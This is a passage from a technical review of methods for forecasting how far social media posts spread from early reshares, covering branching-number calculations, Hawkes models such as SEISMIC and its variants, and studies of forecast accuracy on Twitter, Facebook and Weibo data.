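The weighting by *j* can make a large difference. If 90% of users follow 50 accounts and have 50 followers, while the other 10% follow 500 and have 500 followers, the average user has 95 followers. The average resharer has 287, because users who follow more accounts see more posts. If *C* is 0.3%, the branching number is 0.86, but using the plain average of 95 would give 0.29.

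This shortcut makes it possible to forecast from a young cascade. Suppose *C* is estimated at 0.3% from the early reshares, and another 1,000 followers have received the post but have not yet had time to respond. Those followers should produce three reshares, each starting a branch with an expected size of 1 / (1 − 0.86), or about seven, so the forecast is about 21 further reshares.

The shortcut treats every follower as new, so in the earlier example it would give E a chance of 0.08 instead of the exact 0.0784. The error is small while few people have seen the post and grows as the cascade reaches more of a community.

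The same reasoning also gives the probability of each cascade size. With 200 followers per account and *C* at 0.45%, the average cascade has a size of ten. The probability that none of the 200 followers reshares is 0.9955^200, or 41%, and another 15% of cascades stop after one reshare. More than half of cascades therefore end with at most one reshare, and a few very large ones raise the average to ten.

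Gleeson and colleagues checked the approach on two sets of completed Twitter cascades: 7,736 about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage, and 39,547 of web links from October 2010. The average branching number was 0.46 in the first set and 0.90 in the second. Within each set, it stayed roughly constant over the range of generations they used to calculate it, as the theory requires. The predicted distribution of cascade sizes also matched the data well.

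That match supports the branching idea more than equal probabilities, because the researchers predicted sizes from a curve fitted to the observed numbers of reshares per resharer. When they derived those numbers from the follower graph instead, the independent cascade rule did worse than a "limited attention" rule, under which a user's chance of resharing a given post is inversely proportional to the number of accounts the user follows. In the imaginary population above, a user who follows 500 accounts would be ten times as likely to receive the post but a tenth as likely to reshare it. The two effects cancel, so the average resharer has 95 followers.

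### Too many giants

Earlier tests had found a bigger problem, which is that the model can produce unrealistic cascade sizes. In *Why Do Cascade Sizes Follow a Power-Law?*, Węgrzycki, Pacuk and colleagues (2017) simulated cascades on Twitter's follower graph with one constant reshare probability. The simulated cascades were either smaller than 100 or extremely large, while real cascades from May 2013 showed no such gap. They also cite an earlier estimate that 1.34% of simulated cascades exceed 2,500, about 170 times the real share of 0.008%.

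The jump comes from the threshold at a branching number of one. If every account has 200 followers and each follower reshares with probability 0.6%, the branching number is 1.2. About two-thirds of cascades still die early by chance. The rest grow until they run out of new accounts to reach, and hardly any stop at an intermediate size.

Pacuk and colleagues tried to fix the model using 7.7 million new hashtags from the same period. They ran it on a graph of who had retweeted, mentioned or replied to whom, and defined a hashtag's cascade as everyone who used it. They measured the model's error as the largest difference, at any cascade size, between the predicted and actual share of cascades up to that size.

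| Version of the model | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| Constant infectiousness | 4.5 percentage points |
| Infectiousness falls with each step | 2.1 percentage points |
| Infectiousness falls, and some accounts pick up the hashtag from outside | 1.2 percentage points |

In the first version, which kept infectiousness constant, about 4% of simulated cascades exceeded 10,000 users, compared with 0.01% of real ones. In the second, infectiousness fell from 13.6% in the first step to 1.8% in the second. The third version also let new sources appear at random, representing the mass media, private conversations and other channels missing from the graph. These exogenous arrivals nearly halved the remaining misfit.

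The measure is a poor test of how well a model predicts the large cascades that matter most to a forecaster. Pacuk and colleagues note that a model could score below one percentage point without ever producing a cascade of ten or more. Hashtags are also a favourable case for outside sources, because people can pick one up from television without seeing anyone's post.

It is also unclear whether infectiousness falls from step to step. Gleeson and colleagues found steady branching numbers and showed that growth slows even with constant infectiousness, because more and more cascades have died out. But they pooled all posts, and the cascades that survive to the twentieth generation are probably the most infectious, which could hide a decline within each cascade.

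*Infectivity Enhances Prediction of Viral Cascades in Twitter* (Li, Cranmer and colleagues, 2018) uses a model in which infectiousness varies between posts and decays over time. The data covered 595,460 users and 1.7 million retweets over 33 days in 2012. In the simulation, each follower had about a 0.12% chance per day of retweeting a typical post and a 1.7% chance for the most infectious posts, and these chances shrank by about 1% a day. The simulated cascade sizes closely followed the real ones, partly because Li and colleagues had estimated the distribution of infectiousness from the real sizes.

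The simulation fitted about as well with a scrambled copy of the real follower graph that kept each user's number of connections, or with an artificial network, as it did with the real graph. A good match to the distribution of cascade sizes is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right network.

Letting infectiousness vary between posts helps forecast a single post's spread only if the forecaster can measure that post's infectiousness early. Li and colleagues estimated infectiousness from the first 50 retweets of simulated cascades, where they knew the true values, and their estimates explained 5% of the variation in those values. Adding such estimates to a machine-learning classifier still usually improved its predictions of which real cascades would go viral, but adding them to logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, made no significant difference on the real data.

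## How does a Hawkes model forecast the final number of reshares?

A Hawkes model first estimates how many people who already have a post in their feeds will still reshare it, then adds the further reshares those will cause. It doesn't require data on who follows whom or a history for each pair of accounts, so it suits a post that is only an hour old.

### The rate of resharing

The model describes a cascade by its intensity, the expected number of new reshares per minute at a given moment. If past events happened at times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the intensity at time *t* is

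*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + *φ*(*t* − *t*₁) + *φ*(*t* − *t*₂) + …

Here *μ* is the background rate at which events arrive from outside. Each past event adds a contribution *φ*, which normally shrinks over time.

The hospital post went up at 9:00 and was reshared at 9:04, 9:12 and 9:15. Suppose each event immediately adds 0.05 reshares per minute to the intensity, and this contribution halves every ten minutes. At 9:24, the seed post contributes 0.009, and the three reshares contribute 0.013, 0.022 and 0.027. With no background rate, the intensity is about 0.07, so there is roughly a 7% chance of a reshare in the next minute. When Carla reshares the post at 9:25, the intensity jumps by 0.05 and then starts to fall again.

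The area under one event's curve is the branching number, 0.72 in this example. Each event's number of direct offspring is random, and in *Scaling Hawkes Processes* (2026) it follows a Poisson distribution whose average is the branching number.

Earthquake models need a background rate because new main shocks keep arriving. *Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes* (Kong, Calderon and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers normally set this rate to zero for reshare cascades. The original post is then the only outside event. A constant positive rate would make the forecast useless, because new reshares would keep arriving forever and the expected final count would be infinite.

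### How SEISMIC measures a post's appeal

SEISMIC, the model by Zhao and colleagues, splits each contribution into three factors: the resharer's number of followers, the time they take to react and the post's infectiousness. The intensity is

*λ*(*t*) = *p* × [*n*₀*φ*(*t* − *t*₀) + *n*₁*φ*(*t* − *t*₁) + …]

where *n*₀ is the author's number of followers, *n*₁ is the first resharer's, and *p* is the infectiousness. The curve *φ* is now the memory kernel, a probability distribution of reaction times with a total area of one. The sum in brackets is the rate at which followers reach the point of deciding, and *p* is the chance that each of them reshares.

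Zhao and colleagues estimated the memory kernel from 15 tweets by accounts with very large followings. Nearly all retweets of such tweets come directly from the author's followers, so the time between tweet and retweet is a good measure of reaction time. The kernel was flat for the first five minutes and then fell as a power law, with each doubling of the elapsed time cutting the reaction rate by a little more than half. The table shows the resulting shares, calculated with the default settings of *Predict Information Cascade by Self-Exciting Point Process*, software released by He, Erdogdu and Zhao (2022).

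| Time since the post reached a follower | Share of that follower's chance of resharing already used up |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 19% |
| 30 minutes | 46% |
| 1 hour | 54% |
| 6 hours | 70% |
| 1 day | 78% |
| 1 week | 86% |

The software's exponent differs slightly from the one printed in the original paper. With the printed exponent, the shares would add up to only 97%. Zhao and colleagues hold that the kernel needs to be estimated only once for each network. They estimated theirs from October 2011 Twitter data, and another platform, or the same platform with a different feed, may need a different kernel.

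The kernel's shape affects the forecast because it determines how much of the audience has yet to react. In their tutorial, Rizoiu and colleagues fitted two kernels to the first ten minutes of a retweet cascade about a *New York Times* article on the death of "Mr. Spock". With a power-law kernel, the branching number was 0.92 and the forecast was 216 tweets, close to the true total of 219. With an exponential kernel, which decays much faster, the branching number rose to 0.997 and the forecast to 1,603. The model multiplies the reshares still to come from the current audience by 12.5 at a branching number of 0.92 and by 333 at 0.997.

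With the kernel known, the forecaster can work out how many exposures have had time to take effect. If an author with 10,000 followers posted an hour ago, 54% of those followers count, which makes 5,400 effective exposures. A resharer with the same following who acted five minutes ago adds only 1,900. Write *N* for the combined followers of the author and all resharers, and *N*ₑ for the effective exposures among them. The model expects *p* × *N*ₑ reshares by now. Setting this equal to the observed number, *R*, gives the estimate

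*p* = *R* / *N*ₑ

This is also the maximum likelihood estimate if infectiousness stays constant.

Infectiousness does not stay constant, however. If we assumed it did over a cascade's whole life, every large cascade would appear to have the same infectiousness, exactly at the critical threshold, whatever the post was about. Once everyone has reacted, *N*ₑ equals *N*, and the estimate is the number of reshares divided by the combined followers. In a cascade so large that the author's own followers hardly matter, this equals one divided by the average resharer's number of followers.

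Zhao and colleagues therefore give recent reshares more weight. After an hour, SEISMIC ignores reshares more than 30 minutes old, gives half weight to one from 15 minutes ago and full weight to one happening now, and weights exposures in the same way. This excludes the unstable first minutes, which would bias the estimate upwards. The software by He and colleagues also requires at least five reshares in the window, but the hospital post had only four in total after half an hour.

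### From infectiousness to a final count

The final count is the sum of the reshares so far, the reshares still to come from people already exposed, and all later reshares that descend from this second group.

The number of followers who have still to react is, in effect, *N* − *N*ₑ. They will produce *p*(*N* − *N*ₑ) reshares on average. Each of these reaches *n*\* new followers, where *n*\* is the average following of a resharer, and so causes *p* × *n*\* more. This product is the branching number. The future generations add up to

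*p*(*N* − *N*ₑ) × [1 + *pn*\* + (*pn*\*)² + …]

The bracket is the same geometric series that gave the expected size of a cascade from one post, so it equals 1 / (1 − *pn*\*) when the branching number is below one. The forecast is

Final count = *R* + *p*(*N* − *N*ₑ) / (1 − *pn*\*)

Suppose a post has 100 reshares after one hour. The author has 30,000 followers and the resharers have an average of 100 each, the default in the software by He and colleagues, for a total of 40,000. Given the times of the reshares, 20,000 of these followers count as effective exposures.

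1. Infectiousness is 100 / 20,000 = 0.005, so one in 200 exposed people reshares the post.
2. The branching number is 0.005 × 100 = 0.5.
3. The 20,000 exposures still to take effect will produce 0.005 × 20,000 = 100 reshares directly.
4. Each of those starts a branch with an expected size of 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, which makes 200 further reshares.
5. The forecast is 100 + 200 = 300.

The forecast of 300 is an average over many possible futures. *Describing and Predicting Online Items with Reshare Cascades* (2020) treats the generations of a Hawkes cascade as a Galton–Watson process, a standard model of family trees, with a Poisson number of offspring per event. If every later resharer has exactly 100 followers and *p* really is 0.005, the final count has a standard deviation of about 28, so it would usually fall between 245 and 355. The estimate of *p* is also uncertain, because chance alone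 can shift an observed count of 100 by about 20 either way. That puts *p* between 0.004 and 0.006 and the forecast between 233 and 400. The range extends further above 300 than below it because a higher *p* raises both the number of direct reshares and the size of the branch each one starts.

The forecast rises more and more steeply as the number of early reshares grows. With *N*, *N*ₑ and *n*\* unchanged, 150 reshares in the first hour give a forecast of 750, and 180 give 1,980. At 200, infectiousness reaches 0.01 and the branching number reaches one. When the branching number is one or more, the generations no longer shrink, so the series has no finite sum. The cascade can still die out by chance, but its average final size is infinite, and SEISMIC gives no forecast until the estimated infectiousness falls below 1 / *n*\*, which it usually does as the post gets older.

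The result also depends on whether *n*\* uses the average follower count of all users or only of resharers. In the imaginary population used to illustrate the branching shortcut, the average user had 95 followers and the average resharer had 287. With an infectiousness of 0.005, the branching number would be 0.48 using the average for all users and 1.4 using the average for resharers, and the model could forecast a final number only in the first case.

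### Two correction factors

The formula assumes that infectiousness will stay at its current level and that every follower of a new resharer will be seeing the post for the first time. Zhao and colleagues add two factors to allow for the failure of these assumptions:

Final count = *R* + *α* × *p*(*N* − *N*ₑ) / (1 − *γ* × *pn*\*)

The factor *α* lowers the forecast to account for posts going stale, and *γ* lowers the branching number to account for overlap between resharers' audiences. Both are the same for all posts of a given age. Zhao and colleagues chose the values that gave the smallest median percentage error on popular tweets from one week in October 2011.

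The published *α* is 0.803 after ten minutes, 0.562 after an hour and 0.326 after six hours. After five minutes it is only 0.389, probably because the model still overestimates infectiousness from the unstable start. The choice of *γ* made little difference, so they fixed the product *γn*\* at 20 throughout. With the one-hour values, the example becomes

100 + 0.562 × 0.005 × 20,000 / (1 − 20 × 0.005) = 100 + 56.2 / 0.9 ≈ 162

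The corrections remove more than two-thirds of the predicted growth and raise the infectiousness at which the forecast becomes infinite from 1% to 5%.

When Zhao and colleagues checked the uncorrected formula after one hour, its predictions matched the average outcome almost exactly. But a few huge cascades raise the average, and the tweets they used for fitting had a mean of 210 retweets and a median of 110. Minimising the median error pulls the forecast towards the typical outcome. A reviewer who wants to know how a flagged post will probably end up should therefore prefer 162, while someone adding up the expected reshares of many posts should prefer an average like 300. Either choice assumes that the posts resemble those used to set the correction factors.

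Even without *γ*, overlap causes no error in the forecast if its share of exposures stays constant. Suppose half of the exposures in the example were repeats, and the forecaster counted only new people. *N*, *N*ₑ and *n*\* would all halve, *p* would double to 0.01, and the forecast would still be 300. Overlap causes an error when its share grows, because the followers of later resharers then include a smaller share of new people than the followers of early resharers did.

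### Variants that relax an assumption

A plain Hawkes model sets no limit on how many people can reshare a post. *SIR-Hawkes* (Rizoiu, Mishra and colleagues, 2017) adds one in a model called HawkesN, which multiplies the intensity by the share of a finite population that has not yet reshared and lets each person reshare only once. If 1,000 people might ever reshare a post and 100 have done so, the rate is 10% lower than in the plain model. The forecast stays finite even above the critical threshold. With a branching number of 1.5 and a population of 10,000, a cascade that takes off ends at about 5,800 reshares.

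Rizoiu, Mishra and colleagues proved that the HawkesN rate equals the average rate of new infections in a standard epidemic model, in which people go from susceptible to infected to recovered. The epidemic model gives a distribution of final sizes, which tends to have one peak near zero and another at a large size. A forecaster cannot tell at the start which peak a cascade is heading for. The proof requires an exponential memory kernel. For more general recovery times, *Modeling Information Cascades with Self-exciting Processes via Generalized Epidemic Models* (2019) derives an inequality instead of an equality. The population size is also hard to estimate from a young cascade, and sometimes the data yield no valid estimate.

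SEISMIC does not model daily rhythm or ageing. A post published at midnight may get few reshares until its audience wakes up. *TiDeH* (Kobayashi and Lambiotte, 2016) keeps SEISMIC's kernel but gives infectiousness a 24-hour wave and an exponential decline. In one of the paper's simulated cascades, infectiousness swung 42% above and below its trend over a day, while the trend fell by 39% a day. Because infectiousness declines towards zero, the predicted total stays finite. The model also forecasts the number of retweets in each future hour.

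Estimating the model's four unknowns takes more data than estimating one. With less than 24 hours of observation, Kobayashi and Lambiotte could not reliably estimate the timing of the daily wave or the speed of the decline. When they took the shape as known and estimated only the overall level, one hour was enough. An early forecast therefore depends on past posts having the same daily rhythm as the new one.

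*Modeling the spread of fake news on Twitter* (Murayama, Wakamiya et al., 2020) extends TiDeH to false stories. In its model, a story first spreads as ordinary news. After a correction time, when most users realise it is false, news of its falsity spreads as a second cascade with its own infectiousness. The total posting rate is the sum of the two cascades' rates. The model is useful for analysing a hoax afterwards, since a rise in posts may come from people debunking it. But reliable estimates took about 36 hours of data, and an early forecast cannot include a correction that has not happened yet.

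Some platforms publish only totals, such as YouTube's daily view counts. A forecaster cannot calculate the Hawkes intensity from totals because it depends on the exact time of every past event. The Mean Behaviour Poisson model replaces the intensity with its average over all the histories that the same parameters could produce. This average follows a fixed curve, so the expected count for each day is easy to calculate and compare with the actual count. A forecaster can then use the same parameters directly in the original Hawkes model.

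The method works only if the average changes over time. *Estimating the Hawkes process from a discretely observed sample path* (2024) notes that it fails for a process in a steady state, because the average is constant and many combinations of parameters fit it equally well. A cascade that begins with one post and dies out does not have this problem.

The model by Kong, Calderon and colleagues uses both exact retweet times and running totals. Twitter's sampled data feed contained about 1% of public tweets, but every retweet in it carried the running total at that point. If two consecutive retweets in the sample had totals of 40 and 55, there were 14 others between them at unknown times.

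A standard Hawkes model uses a fixed formula in which each past event raises the rate of new events, and these increases are summed. Neural Hawkes models replace this formula with a neural network that takes the sequence of events as input and outputs the rate. The network can learn, for example, that a burst of reshares exhausts interest in a post.

DeepHawkes, a related model, predicts popularity directly instead of modeling the intensity. The version in *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) represents each user by 50 learned numbers and traces each path from the original post to a resharer. In place of a memory kernel, it learns ten weights and applies one to each path according to how recently the path ended. Such models need many past cascades to train on and do not produce a single infectiousness figure that a reviewer could check by hand.

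Posts compete with or reinforce one another. *Uncovering Social Network Activity Using Joint User and Topic Interaction* (2025) models many cascades and users together, so activity in one cascade can change the rate of activity in another. The same approach can give coordinated accounts their own intensities.

Different models can give very different forecasts for the same post. Kong, Ram and Rizoiu (2021) used *Evently*, a software package that fits several of these models, to apply two of them to a tweet from an account that posts quotations. A power-law Hawkes model predicted 458 retweets and SEISMIC predicted 730. The tweet received 472, but one tweet is not enough to show which model is more accurate.

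### The relation to independent cascades

SEISMIC closely resembles an independent cascade model with realistic timing. *Scalable Influence Estimation in Continuous-Time Diffusion Networks* (2013) uses a continuous-time version of that model, in which a post takes a random time to pass along each follower link. If every link has the same probability of success, *p*, and the same distribution of delays, *φ*, and no two resharers have a follower in common, then a resharer with *n* followers causes new reshares at an average rate of *npφ*. This is the resharer's term in the SEISMIC intensity.

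The two models also predict almost the same number of reshares. In an independent cascade, a resharer with 100 followers and an infectiousness *p* of 0.005 causes no further reshares with probability 0.995^100, or 60.6%. The Poisson distribution in a Hawkes model gives 60.7%. The models differ more when *p* is large, because an independent cascade removes followers from the pool once they reshare, while a plain Hawkes model does not.

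The models also treat shared followers differently. Like the branching shortcut, SEISMIC would count Ed twice if he followed both Ana and Ben. Zhao and colleagues point out that their formula still holds if each resharer's follower count includes only people the post has not already reached. Finding that number requires the follower graph, which SEISMIC was meant to do without. However, SEISMIC can track changes in a post's infectiousness from minute to minute, while the standard independent cascade model fixes its probabilities in advance.

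In their basic forms, the two models share these assumptions:

- **Every reshare has a cause inside the cascade.** After the original post, nothing arrives from outside. *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence* (2010) makes explicit a further assumption of many such models, that each reshare has only one parent.
- **People reshare because the post interests them.** The reaction of those who have seen the post therefore indicates how those who see it later will react.
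- **People decide separately.** Once two followers have seen the same post, whether one reshares it has no bearing on whether the other does, unless one follows the other.
- **Follower links are the routes that posts take.** The followers of the author and the resharers are the audience, and someone who follows none of them will not see the post.
- **The near future resembles the past.** Infectiousness and reaction times stay as they are, or change in the way that they did for earlier posts.

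## How accurate are forecasts made from early reshares?

The best recent models are typically off by a factor of about three when they use a post's first half hour to forecast how many more reshares it will get. They are better at ranking posts, which is often all a reviewer needs. Longer observation windows give better forecasts of total reshares, partly because more of those reshares have already happened.

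### The limit set by chance

Even a perfect model cannot predict exactly how far a post will spread. Suppose a forecaster knows the branching number *n* exactly and expects 100 more reshares from people who already have the post in their feeds. Each of those starts a branch with an average size of 1 / (1 − *n*), as before, and with Poisson offspring the variance of that size is *n* / (1 − *n*)³. The number of branches is also random, which adds 1 / (1 − *n*)² for each expected branch. The variance of all future reshares is therefore

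100 × [*n* / (1 − *n*)³ + 1 / (1 − *n*)²] = 100 / (1 − *n*)³

At a branching number of 0.5, this gives a standard deviation of 28 around an average of 200 future reshares, as in the earlier SEISMIC example. At 0.9, it gives a standard deviation of 316 around an average of 1,000, so the error from chance alone rises from 14% to 32% of the average.

The formula understates how much real cascades vary because it assumes that all resharers have the same number of followers. If nine in ten have 50 followers and the tenth has 550, the average is still 100, but at a branching number of 0.9 the standard deviation rises from 316 to about 530. A cascade's size then depends heavily on whether one of the few large accounts reshares the post.

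A forecaster also has to estimate infectiousness, and near the critical threshold a small error in that estimate affects the forecast more than chance does. The table shows how the forecast changes when the estimate is 10% too low or too high.

| True branching number | Average future reshares | Standard deviation from chance | Forecast if infectiousness is 10% too low | Forecast if it is 10% too high |
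|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 28 | 164 | 244 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 112 | 321 | 917 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 316 | 474 | 11,000 |

In the last case, the mistake raises the expected number of direct reshares only from 100 to 110, but it raises the branching number from 0.9 to 0.99, which makes each branch ten times as large. A 10% error is also common, since it is the standard error of an estimate based on 100 reshares. Reducing it to 1% would take about 10,000 reshares. The hospital post had only four reshares after half an hour, which gives a standard error of about 50%.

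SEISMIC's correction factors remove most of this sensitivity. With the factors for a one-hour-old post, the three forecasts in the last row fall from 474, 1,000 and 11,000 future reshares to about 60, 69 and 77. But if the post's branching number stays at 0.9, the average outcome is 1,000 future reshares, so the corrected forecast is far too low.

### SEISMIC's record on Twitter

Zhao and colleagues tested SEISMIC on tweets from October 2011 that eventually received at least 50 retweets. They set the model's parameters using one week of tweets, tested it on tweets from the next eight days, and counted each tweet's retweets for 14 days.

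After ten minutes, the median error was 25% of the final count, and 95% of forecasts were within 71% of it. After an hour, the median error was 15%, and 95% of forecasts were within 62%. The median error was about 30% lower than that of the competing methods, one of which simply multiplied the count so far by a constant that depends on the tweet's age.

These errors look small next to a factor of three, but they are errors in the final count, which is easier to predict because it includes the retweets that have already happened. Suppose a tweet has 150 retweets after an hour and ends with 200. A forecast of 170 is only 15% below the final count, but it predicts 20 further retweets when there were 50, which is too low by a factor of 2.5.

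The tweets were also unusual, because the 50-retweet minimum left about one tweet for every 10,000 tweets and retweets posted. The models did not start forecasting until a tweet reached 50 retweets, so the ten-minute results cover only tweets that spread fast enough to reach 50 within ten minutes.

SEISMIC was good at finding the biggest tweets. Zhao and colleagues kept a running list of the 500 tweets with the highest forecasts. Of the 100 tweets that ended up with the most retweets, 82 were on the list within an hour of being posted and 93 within six hours. After 15 minutes, 1.8% of tweets, including those spreading most explosively, were still supercritical and so had no finite forecast. A joke about Muammar Gaddafi's death and the singer Justin Bieber, the fifth most retweeted of the 100, stayed supercritical for its first 70 minutes, although it appeared on the list after 30 minutes.

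All of this work is more than a decade old and dates from when Twitter's timeline showed people posts from the accounts they followed. No later test in this section repeats it on a current feed.

### Is a cascade's size predictable at all?

Researchers have disagreed about how predictable a cascade's success is. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) took the optimistic side in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, but they asked whether a cascade that has reached a given size will double, rather than how large a new cascade will finally be. They argued that predicting the final size of a new cascade is a "pathological" task because almost all cascades are small, so a forecaster who always answers "small" is nearly always right.

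In their data, the share of cascades that reach a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size. About half of those with at least five reshares reach ten, and about half of those with at least 25 reach 50. Guessing whether a cascade will double is therefore right about half the time at every stage.

Cheng and colleagues studied 150,572 photos posted publicly on Facebook in June 2013, each with at least five reshares. After the first five, their model predicted whether a photo would reach ten reshares with 79.5% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 92.6% when they compared only the top quarter of photos with the bottom quarter. The speed of the early reshares and views was the most useful predictor. Timing alone gave 78.0% accuracy, while the picture and its caption alone gave 55.8%, little better than guessing. Accuracy was above 80% for photos posted by pages, such as those of companies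 and celebrities, and just under 70% for those posted by individual users.

Predictions of whether a cascade would double in size became more accurate as it grew. But the earliest reshares were less useful for predicting which cascades would become largest when all of them became large. It was much harder to use them to tell apart cascades of 1,000 to 2,000 reshares than cascades of 100 to 200.

Copies of the same photo posted by different people were reshared very different numbers of times, so content cannot explain all of the differences in reach. Once each copy had a few reshares, Cheng and colleagues could still often predict which one would spread furthest.

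Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) were more sceptical in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. They tried to forecast a tweet's retweets before it had any, using the link in the tweet and the record of the account that posted it. Their data covered 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language sites, after a filter removed likely spam and bots.

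The study's best model had an R² of 0.48. R² is the share of the variation between posts that the forecasts account for, where one means perfect forecasts and zero means forecasts no better than guessing the average every time. Nearly all of the 0.48 came from a single input, the average number of retweets that the account's earlier posts had received. Models that used only the content stayed below 0.05, even when their inputs included how well the same link had done before. A fake account created last week has no record to use, so the accuracy of forecasts for its posts would be closer to that of the content-only models.

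The two results are compatible. Martin and colleagues called forecasts from early reshares "peeking" and agreed that they perform much better. They objected that such forecasts show only that a popular post tends to stay popular, not why it became popular. A reviewer sorting a queue can manage without knowing why, but the reason becomes important when someone has bought the early popularity.

Martin and colleagues also tested how well a forecaster could do with perfect information. They simulated cascades on an artificial network of 7 million accounts, with essentially the rules of the independent cascade model. The forecaster could achieve an R² well above 0.48 when it knew every post's branching number and starting account. R² fell substantially if the posts varied in quality or if the forecaster was slightly wrong about their quality. A possible reason, based on the variance formula, is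 that a mix of posts includes some with branching numbers near one, which have the largest chance variation as well as the largest cascades.

Forecasts can be accurate on average but far off for individual cascades. Martin and colleagues cite earlier work on Twitter by Bakshy and others, in which predicted sizes matched average outcomes almost perfectly (R² of 0.98) but explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades.

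### Forecasts from the first half hour

Gupta and colleagues published the most relevant recent test in October 2026. They used FibVID, a collection of Twitter cascades about 295 claims, and forecast how many retweets would arrive after the first 30 minutes. They put all cascades about the same claim in the same data split, so the 352 test cascades concerned 59 claims that did not appear in the training data. They also included posts that nobody retweeted.

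With only the number of retweets so far as input, the R² was 0.307 on a logarithmic scale. The logarithms stop a few giant cascades from dominating the score. Gupta and colleagues then added two measures of how the early retweets were arranged, one for generations and one for time. Both use entropy, which is low when everything falls into one category and higher when it is spread over several:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

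where *p* is the share of posts in each generation, or the share of retweets in each five-minute interval. After half an hour, the hospital cascade has one seed post, three first-generation reshares and one in the second generation. The shares are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.37. If all four reshares had come directly from the seed post, it would be 0.72.

The two measures raised R² to 0.323. The 95% interval for this gain runs from −0.006 to 0.044, so there may be no real gain. The typical forecast was still wrong by a factor of about 3.3. Among the 97 cascades that already had at least 15 posts, counting the original, R² rose more, from 0.248 to 0.395, but the interval for that gain also included zero.

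The typical error in that busier group was a factor of 1.8. With the count as the only input, the busier group had a lower R² than the full set but a much smaller typical error. R² depends on how much the posts vary as well as on forecast accuracy, so values from different datasets are not directly comparable.

A much more elaborate model gives similar results. *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that combines a post's text and images, the accounts involved, the shape of the cascade and the timing of its reshares. It includes a neural network that had already learned general patterns from millions of artificial data tables. The researchers tested the model against 13 other methods on Twitter and Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter.

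The Weibo data consisted of 33,455 posts about 148 news events, and each post had more than five reshares. Zhu and colleagues report the average squared error in the logarithm of the number of reshares still to come. This error was 2.75 for forecasts made after half an hour. If they used base-2 logarithms, as they did in training, those forecasts were typically off by a factor of 3.2. On the same assumption, the factor was 2.8 after an hour. On Twitter, where the typical post got far fewer reshares, it was about 2.2 after either one hour or three.

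Every competing method did worse on this measure. Using the first half hour of reshares on Weibo, DeepHawkes had a factor of about 4.5, and a small neural network with hand-picked inputs such as reshare speed had a factor of 3.9. In a single test run on the same data, removing the part of the new system that tracks reshares over time raised its factor from 3.1 to 3.6. The same change made almost no difference on Twitter.

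Zhu and colleagues did not include SEISMIC or any other classic Hawkes model in their comparison. Kong and colleagues found that neural Hawkes models predicted the final number of retweets clearly better than two classic models, HawkesN and the Mean Behaviour Poisson model, on tweets that mentioned YouTube videos. They also had data on state-backed influence operations from Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia, but they used it to identify the accounts, not to forecast how far their posts would spread.

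### IC-Mamba and suspected influence operations

*Before It's Too Late* (Tian, Booth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing forecasts on influence operations. Its model, IC-Mamba, forecasts a Facebook post's likes, shares, comments and emoji reactions. "IC" stands for interval-censored, not independent cascade. Interval-censored data give running totals at irregular times, so the exact time of each interaction is unknown.

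IC-Mamba is a state space model, a kind of neural network that stores a post's history as a fixed set of numbers, called the hidden state. When a new total arrives, the model updates the state in two steps:

new state = exp(*A* × Δ*t*) × old state + *B* × new data

The first term changes the old state according to Δ*t*, the time since the last total, so a five-minute gap and a five-hour gap have different effects. The second term adds the latest information. The model learns *A* and *B* from past posts. Its other inputs are the post's text and information about the account.

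Tian and colleagues tested the model on two collections of posts. The first has about a million posts from 2019 to 2021 on four themes that attracted a lot of misinformation: Australian bushfires, climate change, vaccination and COVID-19. The second has 746,653 posts from 41 accounts that social scientists suspected of taking part in coordinated information operations. The model forecast each post's final engagement from its first six hours of data.

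| Model | R² on the four themes | R² on the 41 suspected accounts |
|---|---|---|
| IC-Mamba | 0.781–0.796 | 0.723 |
| IC-Mamba without text | 0.770–0.785 | 0.718 |
| IC-Mamba without account information | 0.777–0.792 | 0.716 |
| IC-Mamba without its time features | 0.775–0.790 | 0.711 |
| Transformer Hawkes, a neural Hawkes model | 0.718–0.733 | 0.652 |
| Mean Behaviour Poisson | 0.643–0.656 | 0.566 |

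Every model did worse on the suspected accounts than on the themes. IC-Mamba left about 28% of the variation unexplained on the accounts, compared with 20% to 22% on the themes. Removing the text lowered R² more than removing the time features did on the themes (0.011 against 0.006), but less on the accounts (0.005 against 0.012). Tian and colleagues suggest that this may reflect deliberate timing by the operators, though the differences are small. The lower score on the accounts cannot be attributed to coordination alone, because the two collections also differ in period, subject and audience. Some posts from the 41 accounts drew a million reactions, while climate posts rarely drew more than 10,000.

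Tian and colleagues' forecasts from six hours of data had errors of 0.118 to 0.143 for the bushfire theme and the suspected accounts. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives these as results for the "crucial first 15-30 minutes". They also tested shorter windows on the climate theme, where errors were higher at 15 minutes and fell fastest during the first hour. All these errors are on a rescaled measure, so they do not translate into a number of shares.

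In another of their tests, the model predicted the next running total instead of the final one, and it was less accurate when it had less data. With six hours of history, its error was 0.139 to 0.150 on the themes and 0.175 on the suspected accounts. Within the first hour, when it typically had two to nine totals, the error was about 17% higher on the themes (0.164 to 0.175) and 34% higher on the accounts (0.235). Forecasts for the suspected operators' posts were therefore least accurate in the first hour, when a warning would be most useful.

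The scores may also be higher than a platform would get with a new campaign. Final engagement includes everything from the first six hours, and Tian and colleagues do not report how well a simple multiple of the six-hour total would have predicted it. They dropped posts with fewer than four recorded intervals, the ones with the least data. They also trained on the earliest 70% of posts and tested on the latest 15%. With only 41 accounts and about 18,000 posts each, the test posts came largely from accounts that were also in the training data, whereas a new operation would have no such history. Gupta and colleagues' split by claim is a stricter test of how well a model generalizes.

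The pretraining data may also have included the test posts. Before the main training, Tian and colleagues trained the model on 1.78 million posts, which is the size of both collections combined. They state that splitting by date kept future information out of training, but they do not describe removing the test posts from this first stage. If those posts stayed in, the model had already learned from their engagement histories before it was tested.

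IC-Mamba also forecasts the total engagement with an opinion across many posts, a separate task with problems of its own.

### Why ranking is easier than counting

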